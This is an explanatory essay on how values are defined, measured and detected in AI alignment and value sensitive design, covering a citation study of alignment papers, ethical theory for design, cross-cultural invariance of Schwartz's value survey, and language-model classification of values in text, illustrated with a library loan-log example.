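Researchers who train language models have often started with comparisons between answers rather than a list of values or fieldwork. Usually, a model produces two answers, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what researchers in this area take values to be. They began with four highly cited papers on the subject, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that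 cited them, ranked these by citations, and kept 94 that treated values as a central concern. Two of five annotators read each paper and answered the same questions about it.

The table gives some of their findings and the rate at which annotators agreed on the underlying question. Kappa corrects that rate for chance, so 0 means the agreement expected from guessing and 1 means perfect agreement.

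| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Did not say whose values were meant | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Treated values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |
| Described values "thinly", as something to calculate with, apart from any social setting | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |

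Agreement of 75 per cent is only a little better than guessing. Suppose two annotators each answer "no definition" for a random 80 per cent of the papers without reading any. They will both say "no definition" for 64 per cent and both say the opposite for 4 per cent, so they will agree on 68 per cent. Real agreement of 75 per cent is 7 points higher, which is about 0.22 of the 32-point improvement possible.

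The finding about preferences is therefore the most dependable of the five, and the one about static values is too unreliable to support much. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but the fifteen figures they list average about 70 per cent. They discussed many of their disagreements and left some unresolved. They also say that the questions were subtle and hard to reduce to two or three answers.

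The sample also leans towards preferences, because the four starting papers include some of the best-known work on learning from human feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to use the same method. The study describes an influential branch of alignment research up to 2024, but it doesn't show what researchers across the whole field think now.

Even so, the gap it describes is real. One of the four starting papers, from OpenAI, stated explicitly that its model had learned the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Most of the others did not specify whose preferences their models had learned. This matters outside research too, because customers may rely on the word "aligned". Citing an article by one of their co-authors, Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because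 the company claimed they were aligned with values, and that nobody had independently evaluated the claim.

They are less convincing about Schwartz, whose theory they class as "ultimately monistic" because people resolve conflicts by ranking their values. But they define monism as the view that a single value, such as pleasure, explains the worth of everything else, and Schwartz has at least ten values that he doesn't reduce to one. Someone who ranks benevolence above achievement still cares about both. Annotators agreed only 54 per cent of the time on whether a paper was monist or pluralist, so the distinction may be too unclear for this kind of count.

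### The missing premise

When a researcher lets preferences stand in for values, the ethical objection is easy to see, because a click establishes only what somebody chose. But the objection applies equally to a careful survey or a year of interviews. Written out in full, the reasoning from stakeholders to system looks like this:

1. The stakeholders value X.
2. The system should promote whatever its stakeholders value.
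3. Therefore the system should promote X.

Designers tend to state the first line and the third but omit the second. Data cannot supply that missing premise, because it concerns what ought to happen. Philosophers call the inference from the first line directly to the third the naturalistic fallacy.

The premise that designers should build in whatever stakeholders value is hard to believe once stated. Schwartz describes values without judging whether they are morally good. His theory counts power, which includes control over other people, as a basic value in the same sense as benevolence, and tradition covers both kind and cruel customs. Power usually ranks near the bottom. If it ranked first in some town, Schwartz would record that fact, but a designer who accepted the premise would have to help the townspeople dominate one another.

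Universal agreement would not justify the premise, because everyone could be wrong. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, therefore agree with Alan Borning and Michael Muller that VSD need not decide whether any values are universal.

The premise also implies contradictory requirements. The parent values being able to see the log and the teenager values keeping it hidden, so the library should both show it and hide it. It is more plausible that the library has some reason to do what each of them wants, but a programmer can't work out from that what code to write.

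A narrow version of the premise is correct. When a choice affects only the person making it, such as how adventurous a reader's recommendations are, that person's values should normally decide, and the library needs no moral theory to justify the setting. Most of the disputes about the log, however, involve choices that affect other people.

### An ethical theory for VSD

Friedman and colleagues haven't overlooked this gap, but the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits made a more precise objection in *What Values in Design?* (2011). She argued that VSD has no method for telling genuine moral values from the "mere preferences, wishes, and whims" of the people involved. A team following VSD exactly could list the teenager's wish to read unobserved beside a trustee's wish for a blue logo, with no procedure for determining which was the moral value.

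Jacobs and Huldtgren conclude that practitioners should adopt an ethical theory and name it at the start of a project. Readers could then see the researchers' commitments, which VSD publications often leave unstated. The theory would also give practitioners grounds for ranking conflicting values. Jacobs and Huldtgren consider three kinds of ethical theory.

A top-down theory applies one general principle, such as the utilitarian rule of producing the most happiness. Jacobs and Huldtgren think such principles are too abstract to settle a particular case. A team working from the bottom up would compare its case with others on which people already agree, perhaps likening its log to a doctor's notes. But deciding what makes the two cases alike also requires a principle.

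Some critics of Value Sensitive Design prefer a mid-level ethical theory, which consists of several principles for one field. The best-known example is in medicine, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress propose respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. People with different ultimate theories can often agree on principles at this level. A Kantian and a utilitarian may disagree about why autonomy matters and still both want research subjects to give consent.

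The library staff could then reason that autonomy favours letting the teenager read unobserved, while avoiding harm favours telling someone if there are signs of danger. To turn this into a rule, they would specify who may tell whom, about what, and when. They might decide that a librarian may act on something a teenager says at the desk, but never on a loan record alone. The first part of that rule concerns staff, and a programmer can enforce the second by blocking access to the records.

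Jacobs and Huldtgren partly concede a difficulty with the proposal. People rank and specify the same principles differently, and it is unclear how to justify one ranking over another. Jacobs and Huldtgren also let teams choose their theory. Besides the medical principles, they suggest Martin Peterson's geometric account of moral principles and the capability approach, which asks what people are really able to do and be. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* starts from the same criticisms and builds on the capability approach. If these theories lead to different designs, the team's choice of theory determines the result and needs its own justification.

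Naming a theory still helps, because a parent who disagrees with the library can see which principle to dispute. Jacobs and Huldtgren sensibly add that the theory must be simple enough for people who aren't ethicists to use.

### Lists, procedures and rights

According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Friedman and Hendry decline the advice because they see moral discourse as "rife with disagreement", and they offer their list of values as a heuristic, or practical aid. Hendry, Friedman and Ballard similarly call VSD a "formative" framework, as distinct from a prescriptive one or a descriptive one that records what designers do.

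The list still provides some of the guidance that a theory would. Its values have roots in deontology, which judges actions by duties and rights, and in consequentialism, which judges them by their results. A designer who relies on the list replaces the missing premise with a better one, which is that the system should promote what stakeholders value if ethicists have found good reasons to care about it. This premise excludes a desire for domination or a preference for blue logos. It doesn't help when two listed values conflict, which is when the two traditions are most likely to disagree. For example, a consequentialist might open the log to parents if doing so would prevent one serious harm a year, while a deontologist might still refuse.

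*Value-sensitive design and global digital health* suggests that moral values are those that override others, so costs and user satisfaction count only as factors in a trade-off. This is circular as a test for unfamiliar cases, because a designer has to know which value should take priority before calling it moral. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* asks teams to examine whether a design is morally acceptable as well as whether people accept it. Teams should do this, but they still need a standard for judging what is morally acceptable.

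Another reply bases the standard on how people reach a decision. Van de Wal and colleagues take up an argument by Alessandra Cenci and Dylan Cawthorne that legitimacy depends on procedures for combining values, justifying them and turning them into binding results. The premise becomes that the system should promote whatever a fair procedure produces. This suits a public library, whose board can hold hearings, publish its reasons and hear appeals. People who lose may then accept the result even if they still disagree. Van de Wal and colleagues also want identifiable people to answer for each decision, which is difficult when several agencies share a system and each can blame another.

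A fair procedure can produce an unjust rule. A town could hold fair hearings and still vote to report every teenager who borrows a book about being gay. Someone who objects to the result has to appeal to something other than the procedure.

The usual proposal is that a system may promote what people value as long as it violates nobody's rights. Aizenberg and van den Hoven, for instance, begin their hierarchy with the rights in the European Union's charter, so that no majority of stakeholders can vote them away. This proposal is the most convincing of the replies because people have to agree on only a few prohibitions and can still argue about the rest. A fair procedure can then choose among the designs that rights permit. Rights don't determine how much weight local authors should get, for example, so the library's board could settle that by a vote.

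Rights are less decisive about the log. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child protects a child's privacy but also respects parents' right to guide the child in keeping with the child's developing capacities. Most people would let the parents of a six-year-old see the loans, but many would hesitate if the child were fifteen. The Convention sets no age at which the child's privacy should prevail, so the library would have to choose one and defend it.

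## Whether the same values hold across cultures and predict behaviour

Governments can extend a child's right to privacy across borders by signing a convention. Values don't spread that way, so whether people in two countries hold the same ones is a question of fact. "Universal" can mean three different things here:

- People everywhere recognise the same values as goals that somebody might have.
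- The values fit together in the same way everywhere, so that tradition conflicts with stimulation in every country, for example.
- Scores mean the same everywhere, so that an average of 4.5 for security in one country shows more concern than an average of 4.0 in another.

A library that uses Schwartz's list as a checklist assumes only that people in different cultures recognise the same values. If it uses the value circle to foresee conflicts, it also assumes that those values are structured the same way across cultures. If it gives two towns different settings because their average scores differ, it needs the scores to be comparable, which is the hardest of the three assumptions to establish. Schwartz's maps from 20 countries and later 49 cultural groups are evidence about structure and, less directly, about recognition. They don't show whether scores are comparable, because they are based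 on correlations within each group, which would stay the same if everyone in the group answered one point higher.

### How a questionnaire can mislead

Suppose a questionnaire asks people how much they resemble someone who wants to live in a safe place. Each person has some real degree of concern for security, which nobody can observe directly, and the answer depends on it like this:

answer = starting point + slope × concern

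The slope is how far the answer rises when concern rises by one point. Here are invented figures for three towns.

| Town | Formula | Answer when concern is 4 | Answer when concern is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 + 0.8 × concern | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| B | 0.4 + 0.8 × concern | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| C | 3.0 + 0.3 × concern | 4.2 | 4.5 |

People in B answer 0.6 points lower than equally concerned people in A, perhaps because strong answers sound boastful in B. A researcher who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that people in B care less about security. But an extra point of concern raises the answer by 0.8 in both towns, so the researcher could still test whether people who care about security dislike the library's log in each town, and compare the results. In C, answers barely change with concern, perhaps because the question was poorly translated. The answers in A and C match when concern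 is 4, but only by coincidence.

Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers usually test for it in three stages:

1. Configural invariance: the same questions belong to the same values in every group.
2. Metric invariance: the slopes are also equal, as in A and B. Researchers can then compare how values relate to age, opinions or behaviour.
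3. Scalar invariance: the starting points are equal too. Researchers can then compare averages.

Researchers fit one statistical model to all the groups, then require more of its parameters to be equal across groups at each stage and check how much worse the model fits the data. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

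### Ten values that became seven

In 2002 and 2003, the European Social Survey asked 39,596 people in 20 countries 21 questions about values, three on universalism and two on each of Schwartz's other nine values. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested whether the answers were comparable across countries. Some pairs of the ten values rose and fell together so closely that the model couldn't separate them. When they analysed each country alone, they could distinguish eight values in countries such as Denmark and Spain but only five in Greece, Hungary and Slovenia. For the joint analysis they merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven.

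Of the 61 pairs of values that were merged in the separate countries, 59 were neighbours on the value circle, as one would expect if adjacent values overlap. Merging them still loses information for designers. Someone who is devoted to friends may care little about strangers, and a combined score for benevolence and universalism doesn't show this difference.

| What the model holds equal across the 20 countries | CFI |
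|---|---|
| Which questions belong to which value | 0.914 |
| The slopes as well | 0.905 |
| The slopes and the starting points | 0.816 |

The top figure is somewhat inflated, because it was 0.879 before the researchers let four questions count towards other values too. They accepted metric invariance but rejected scalar invariance. A researcher can therefore test whether people who value tradition more also go to church more in both Poland and Portugal, but shouldn't rank all 20 countries by how much their people value tradition.

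Comparisons between fewer countries sometimes work. Davidov and colleagues could compare Denmark with Spain after allowing five questions to have different starting points in the two countries. Spaniards rated security 0.91 points higher than Danes did on the six-point scale, and Danes rated hedonism 0.40 points higher than Spaniards did. The two countries did not differ on stimulation.

The team also tested whether the distances between the seven values were the same in every country, and they were not. So the order of the values may be much the same everywhere, while the strength of each conflict varies. They cite work by Johnny Fontaine and colleagues, who found that self-direction and universalism oppose power and security more sharply in richer societies and in those that give individuals more autonomy. A library in Sweden may therefore face a sharper conflict between these values than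 a library in a poorer country that uses the same questionnaire.

Knoppen and Saris (2009) questioned whether merging the values was meaningful and offered an alternative in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?* Maps drawn from the same survey also separated all ten values in 15 of the 20 countries. Davidov and colleagues think this is because mapping focuses on how questions differ, while their own method focuses on what questions share. Most values had only two questions, so the finding of seven values probably has more to do with the short questionnaire than with how Europeans think.

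Some methodologists consider exact equality too strict. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* applied a looser test to 274,447 respondents in 15 countries. The test tolerates small differences between countries, which is sensible when the difference of interest is large. A gap of 0.05 between the starting points of towns A and B would hardly matter, but a gap of 0.6 would ruin the comparison.

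Comparisons over time have become less reliable as the survey has continued. Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, found that researchers could compare averages between the first two rounds, two years apart, within each of 19 countries. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* covers eleven rounds, from 2002 to 2024, with 374,565 respondents. Only 17 of the 35 countries that took part more than once had even metric invariance over time, and the model's fit tended to worsen. But the same analysis found that average patterns were comparable between countries when it ignored the survey year. A town tracking its values over twenty years couldn't assume that the questions had kept their meaning.

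### Longer questionnaires and poorer countries

Using the 57-question revision, Schwartz and Cieciuch found metric invariance across their 49 groups for the values in self-transcendence, openness to change and conservation. The values in self-enhancement came close after two adjustments. Scalar invariance failed for all four sets of values. For openness to change, the comparative fit index (CFI) fell from 0.930 to 0.823 when the model required equal intercepts across groups.

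The revision distinguishes more values than the old 21 questions did, but partly because the test was easier. Davidov and colleagues put all the values into one model, while Schwartz and Cieciuch used a separate model for each higher-order group, so their models did not test whether face could be distinguished from dominance, for example.

The self-enhancement model fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arab Israelis, and across the 49 groups its fit correlated at 0.55 with the Human Development Index. Separate scores for achievement, dominance and wealth are therefore least trustworthy in poorer countries. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, reports high internal consistency for versions of the PVQ in South African and Chinese samples, but a questionnaire can be consistent within each country without its scores being comparable between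 countries.

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed recent test outside the West. Their Chinese data, from 2023 and 2024, showed the two large oppositions that Schwartz predicted, but some values were out of place. The two halves of benevolence, caring and dependability, lay opposite each other, with dependability between self-enhancement and conservation. The researchers suggest that being trustworthy in China is closely tied to success and duty. Personal and societal security lay close to universalism, perhaps because people see their own safety as part of everyone's. Societal security was also the most important value overall, whereas benevolence usually ranks first.

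A program that averaged caring and dependability into one benevolence score would combine values from opposite sides of this map. The sample's average age was about 21, so the map may describe Chinese students better than older Chinese people.

Wang and colleagues found scalar invariance between men and women but not between age groups. The library would most like to compare teenagers with their parents. If invariance also fails between age groups in its town, a gap between the two groups' average security scores could come from how they answer questions rather than from how much they value security.

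The European Social Survey has since replaced its questions about values. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-question version for the 2025–26 round. Each question is a single sentence about "this person", so men and women no longer need separate forms. The new version covers all nineteen narrow values, with two questions for achievement and one for each of the others. For those eighteen, researchers can't check whether answers to different questions about the same value agree. At the time of the paper, nobody had tested the new version for measurement invariance.

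Before using the questionnaire, the team interviewed 21 people in Arabic, German and Russian about how they understood the questions. Most understood them as intended. But some Ukrainian refugees asked whether to describe themselves before the war or now, and some interviewees were unsure which state "the state" meant. The team added the word "now" to the introduction and told translators that "the state" is the one where the respondent lives. These people recognised the values well enough, but had difficulty giving a single set of scores because their lives were unsettled.

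### The same dispute within VSD

Friedman, Kahn and Borning wrote in 2006 that certain values are universal, meaning only that all cultures recognise them. They accepted that a value can take very different forms. Inuit families in an igloo, for instance, have no separate rooms but have conventions that give people some privacy. On this view, a value looks universal when described abstractly, though the acts that express it differ between cultures. That is plausible, but the claim is hard to test because almost any custom of leaving people alone could count as privacy.

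Borning later helped to criticise this position. In 2012 he and Michael Muller argued that VSD claimed too much, which discouraged other designers from adopting it. They made four proposals:

- VSD should moderate its position on universal values and allow for a plurality of views.
- Anyone who publishes a list of values should put it in context.
- Publications should give more room to the participants' own voices.
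- Researchers should make their own voices clear too.

A list of values might come with a note on who drew it up, where, and for what kind of system. A librarian in Osaka could then see that Friedman's thirteen values come mostly from American work on computing, and look harder for values the list leaves out.

Friedman, Hendry and colleagues (2020) reply in *The future of value sensitive design* that many of these proposals are now part of VSD. Their example is a section called "Researcher Stance", in which researchers disclose their background, relation to the participants and any personal values that might matter. This answers the fourth proposal well but is weaker evidence about the other three. The reply also comes in an outline for a conference panel that included VSD's founders, who are not neutral judges of how much has changed.

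VSD works nearly as well if values aren't universal, because a team that talks to its own stakeholders doesn't need people elsewhere to share their values. Universality matters more for Schwartz's theory, because a programmer who stores users' scores on its nineteen values in two countries needs each score to mean the same thing in both.

### From values to behaviour

Schwartz regards values as motives, so people who care about stimulation should do more exciting things than people who don't. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared the ten values with common behaviours that express them.

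| Link with behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

The bottom row is a problem for the library, because a parent who wants to see the log is probably acting on security, and a librarian who worries about a teenager is acting on benevolence. One common explanation for the weak links is that social pressure leads most people to join the queue and help a friend move house whatever their values. The evidence for this is mixed. Among 1,857 people in four countries, the link between values and behaviour was no weaker for more common behaviours.

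Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, describe the links in earlier research as "usually weak to moderate". They propose that a value affects behaviour more when it matters more to the person, a pattern that a single correlation for the whole sample would hide. To test this, they estimated the correlation at different levels of the value's importance. The idea makes sense, because a difference between two people who care little about tradition hardly matters, while a difference between two fairly devout people may affect which of them goes to church every week. But the four-country data showed no such effect, so a designer shouldn't count on it.

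The correlation between values and behaviour also depends on how researchers measure behaviour, and they often rely on self-reports. Someone who likes to think of herself as adventurous may overstate both how much she values adventure and how often she seeks it, which inflates the correlation. Ratings by a partner avoid some of this, though partners see only part of a person's life and may repeat what the person has told them. The library's log records what people borrowed, but a loan can have many motives. Designers who want to predict clicks or loans should therefore expect weaker links than studies of self-reported behaviour suggest.

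### What a correlation of 0.3 can tell a system

Psychologists usually call a correlation of 0.3 moderate. Suppose, with invented figures, that this is the correlation among 1,000 readers between their stimulation scores and the number of new authors they try in a year. Squaring 0.3 gives 0.09, so differences in stimulation account for 9 per cent of the variation in trying new authors. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the readers divide roughly like this:

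| | Try more new authors than most | Try fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 readers with higher stimulation scores | 300 | 200 |
| 500 readers with lower scores | 200 | 300 |

The library could use this to decide who gets a leaflet about new authors. If it sent the leaflet to the 500 readers with higher scores, it would reach 300 adventurous borrowers, compared with about 250 if it chose 500 readers at random. But a program that labelled each reader as adventurous or cautious from the score alone would be wrong about 400 of the 1,000.

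The prediction for one reader is even less precise. Suppose readers try ten new authors a year on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of five. For a reader whose stimulation score is one standard deviation above average, the best guess is 11.5 authors, and 95 per cent of such readers would try between about 2 and 21. Without the questionnaire, the best guess would be 10, with a range of about 0 to 20.

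A better questionnaire would help only a little. Unreliable measurement weakens a correlation according to this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the value score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

If the true correlation between values and behaviour is 0.45 and the behaviour measure has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.30 with the European Social Survey's old 21 questions, whose average reliability was 0.57. It would be about 0.35 with the 57-question revision, whose average reliability was 0.76. By asking each reader the 36 extra questions, the library would raise the share of readers it labelled correctly from 60 to 61 per cent.

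### Comparing groups, describing people and predicting choices

If a questionnaire shows metric invariance across two groups, a researcher can compare how each group ranks its values, or test whether a value relates to an opinion in the same way in both. Comparing the average level of one value also requires scalar invariance, or something close to it, for those particular groups. The library shouldn't announce that its teenagers value security less than their parents do until somebody has checked this.

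Value scores can describe one person only in broad terms. Schwartz and Cieciuch report an average reliability of 0.70 for the nineteen values and 0.84 for the four higher-order groups. At 0.70, the margin of error around a person's score is about 1.1 standard deviations in either direction, which is wide enough to move an average reader well into the top or bottom fifth. At 0.84, it is about 0.8 standard deviations. A program can often tell a person's strongest priorities from the weakest, but its behaviour shouldn't depend on which of two values ranks fifth and which sixth. It would also be wise to show readers their profile and let them correct it.

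The evidence for value scores is weakest when they are used to predict a single choice. A library could still use them to make its first suggestions to a new reader who hasn't borrowed anything yet. Someone who scores high on stimulation might see slightly more adventurous suggestions, which does little harm if the guess is wrong and the reader can change the setting. But a security score is no basis for deciding whether a parent wants to see a teenager's loans, especially since the library can ask the parent.

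## Whether values can be read reliably from text

Few of the library's readers will answer 57 questions, and a survey can't measure the values in a book. Researchers therefore try to infer values from existing text. The library has thousands of book descriptions and reviews, and companies have posts and chat logs. Text might also show what people hide in a survey. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *EAVIT* that a selfish person is unlikely to answer "no" when asked about caring for others, but may show signs of selfishness on social media.

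Most projects follow the same steps:

1. Choose a list of values, usually Schwartz's.
2. Write a definition of each value.
3. Have several people label the same examples.
4. Train a model on their labels, or give a language model the list and ask it to choose.
5. Measure how well people agree with one another and with the model.

The resulting label can mean three different things. Suppose a reader reviewing a novel on the library's website writes, "The old customs of this village ruin everyone who lives by them."

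- The text mentions a value. The review is clearly about tradition.
- The text endorses or opposes the value. The review opposes tradition, at least in this village.
- The author holds the value. The review says little about this, since a devout reader could have written it as a fair summary of the plot.

To sort books by theme, the library only needs to know which values a text mentions. To find books that a traditional reader will like, it also needs to know whether the text supports or opposes those values. To profile a reviewer, it needs evidence about the person, which a correct label on a review doesn't provide.

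### Kappa and F1

Two people can agree about a rare value simply because both of them hardly ever see it. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two librarians read the same 100 book descriptions, and each marks 30 as expressing security and 6 as expressing hedonism.

| | Security | Hedonism |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the description | 20 | 1 |
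| Only one marks it | 20 | 10 |
| Neither marks it | 60 | 89 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 58% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.11 |

For security, the agreement expected by chance is 0.58, which is the sum of 0.3 × 0.3 (both librarians say yes) and 0.7 × 0.7 (both say no). The librarians agreed more often about hedonism, but of the 11 descriptions that at least one of them marked for it, both marked only one.

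To compare a program with a set of accepted labels, researchers usually report the F1 score. Suppose 10 of the 100 descriptions express tradition, and a program marks 8 descriptions, 6 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the true cases that it finds, is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

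This program is right about 94 of the 100 descriptions, only four more than a program that never marked anything. The second program's F1 would be 0.

### Three collections of labelled text

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built *VALUENET*, an early large dataset for Schwartz's ten values. They searched an existing collection of short social scenarios for words connected with each value, so they probably missed scenarios that express a value in unexpected words. Four crowdworkers then judged whether each scenario would serve a given value, harm it or have nothing to do with it. The workers agreed 64.9 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. The researchers kept only scenarios on which at least three workers agreed, so the dataset is easier to judge than ordinary text.

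In 2022 Johannes Kiesel and colleagues studied arguments, in which people often rely on a value without naming it. For their dataset, Webis-ArgValues-22, three crowdworkers read each argument and answered yes or no for each of 54 values. The researchers grouped these into Schwartz's 19 values plus a twentieth category, objectivity. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) gives the annotators' agreement as 0.49, on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

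About 95 per cent of those arguments came from the United States. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) therefore added arguments from other sources, including a European Union debate platform and an Islamic religious text. Annotators answered 774,360 yes-or-no questions about the 4,780 new arguments. Software combined each set of three answers into one label, and the researchers checked 727 arguments, including those where the label was close to undecided.

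The extended dataset is still uneven. Nearly four-fifths of its arguments come from one collection, which crowdworkers wrote on 71 set topics. Justice appears in 24 per cent of the arguments, but privacy in only 1.8 per cent and loyalty to friends in 0.4 per cent. A program trained on this dataset would have fewer than 200 examples of privacy to learn from, and privacy is the value the library most needs it to recognise.

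| Dataset | Texts | Values | Annotators per text | Earlier score | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | 21,374 scenarios | 10 | 4 | Accuracy 0.67 | Accuracy 0.78 |
| Webis-ArgValues-22 | 5,270 arguments | 54, in 20 categories | 3 | F1 0.33 (BERT, a 2018 model) | F1 0.66 |
| Touché23-ValueEval | 9,324 arguments | 54, in 20 categories | 3 | F1 0.56 (best in a 2023 competition) | F1 0.69 |

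The 2025 scores are from Zhu and colleagues, who used a modified version of ValueNet, so the two figures in that row aren't strictly comparable. In their system, a small model trained on labelled arguments with written explanations processes each text five times. The system accepts the values that come up nearly every time and sends the doubtful ones, about three of the twenty on average, to a larger model such as GPT-4o, with their definitions. GPT-4o alone scored no higher than 0.58 on Touché23-ValueEval, even when the researchers asked it about each value separately and had it reason first.

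If precision and recall are both about 0.69, a program misses roughly three in ten of the values that people marked, and roughly three in ten of the values it marks are wrong. The same system's accuracy was 0.94, mostly because each argument involves few of the twenty categories. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may score higher. But the people who produced the accepted labels agreed only moderately, so it is hard to say what a perfect score would mean.

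These scores concern whether a text mentions a value, not whether it endorses it. Zhu and colleagues told their models to pick out values that a text prominently "reflected or opposed", so an argument for keeping old customs and an argument for abandoning them could both be labeled "tradition". ValueNet distinguishes support from opposition, but its labels concern the scenario, and nobody asked what the scenario's author cared about.

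### A thousand Russian texts

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) sets the simpler task of choosing which of Schwartz's ten values a short Russian text expresses most clearly. The researchers started with about 70,000 texts, most of them on sensitive topics or from a collection of inappropriate messages. A specialised model labelled the texts, and GPT-4.1-mini relabelled 43,165 of them. The two models chose the same value for only a third of these. From that third, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value, with the agreed value as the reference label. These 1,000 texts were probably much clearer than average.

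Twelve people then labelled the texts, with two working independently on each text. They had definitions and examples of all ten values to consult.

| Who chose the reference label | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Both people | 61.1% |
| Only one of them | 33.9% |
| Neither | 5.0% |

At least one of the two people agreed with the reference label for 95.0 per cent of the texts, so it was nearly always a reasonable reading. They agreed with each other on only 62.4 per cent (kappa 0.582), so the label often wasn't the only reasonable reading. Two librarians labelling the library's books this way could easily disagree about more than a third of them, and book descriptions are probably less clear than these texts.

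Twenty language models did the same task with the names of the values but no definitions. On average, their first choice matched the reference label 68.3 per cent of the time, and one of their top three choices matched it 89.2 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched it 85.9 per cent of the time on its first choice, compared with 78.1 per cent for individual people. Models had chosen the reference labels, so the test favours readings that models tend to produce, and Gemma's higher score doesn't show that it reads values better than people do. On the 611 texts where both people had confirmed the label, the models' average first-choice score was only slightly higher, at 70.6 per cent.

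Half of the models' errors (50.9 per cent) were neighbours of the right value on Schwartz's circle. If each model had made its usual mistakes at random, the figure would have been 24.4 per cent. Only 6.4 per cent of errors were opposite values. When a model chose a neighbour, the reference label was usually its second or third choice. These four confusions were among the most common:

| Reference label | Models' answer | How often | How often the reverse happened |
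|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Schwartz would expect some of this, since he holds that neighbouring values blend into one another. But that overlap should produce errors in both directions, as it does between stimulation and hedonism, and the other three confusions run almost entirely one way. To find out why, Chetvergov and colleagues read 62 texts that at least half the models had misclassified in the same way. The models tended to classify a demand for fairness to everyone as kindness towards particular people, following a rule as concern for the safety it brings, and inherited custom as obedience. A library that relied on these models might shelve a book about equal access to schools with stories about charity.

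Errors in a consistent direction don't cancel out when a program adds up many labels. Across all the texts, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0 points. Confusing one value with a neighbouring one can affect even these broad groups, because some neighbouring values belong to different groups. For example, the models often mistake protective action for domination, and so label security, a conservation value, as power, a self-enhancement value.

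The errors also depend on the model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B usually labelled hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B usually labelled stimulation texts as hedonism. If the library switched from one of these last two models to the other, its collection would seem to have shifted between stimulation and hedonism even though the books were the same.

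A program might make fewer such errors if it used the relationships between the values instead of assigning each label separately. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) proposes using the geometry of Schwartz's circle for this.

Chetvergov and colleagues did not record who holds a value expressed in a text. A story about a greedy landlord can express power as a value very clearly even if the narrator, the tenants and the author all detest it.

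### When readers disagree

Qiu and colleagues discarded scenarios that divided their annotators, and Mirzakhmedova and colleagues merged each set of answers into one. Both methods make sense for disagreement caused by carelessness, but in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) examined the individual answers in Touché23-ValueEval and found disagreements that look sensible. For example, one argument favours a multi-party system because it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator connected this with universalism, perhaps because more parties give more people a chance to take part. Another chose achievement and personal security, perhaps because such a system might solve problems better.

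The researchers tried to predict which arguments annotators would disagree about, using the eight most common values and the four annotators whose work overlapped most. Predicting each annotator's labels and then comparing them did worse than random guessing. Training a model directly on whether the annotators had disagreed worked much better, with an F1 of 0.80 against 0.51 for random guessing. A library could use such a model to decide which descriptions need a second librarian, and the chair of a public meeting could use it to decide when to ask people what they mean.

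Agreement can also be far lower than in the large datasets. In *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five people labelled 50 comments that residents of a Dutch municipality had written about energy policy. Their kappa for values was 0.0144, barely better than chance, although they agreed fairly well on each comment's topic (0.514). A small language model given no information about the five people predicted each person's value labels with an average F1 of 0.22. This rose to 0.35 when the researchers gave the model that person's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for ten comments, including the comment whose values it was predicting. Scores improved for all five people, but a library wouldn't normally have such labels from its readers.

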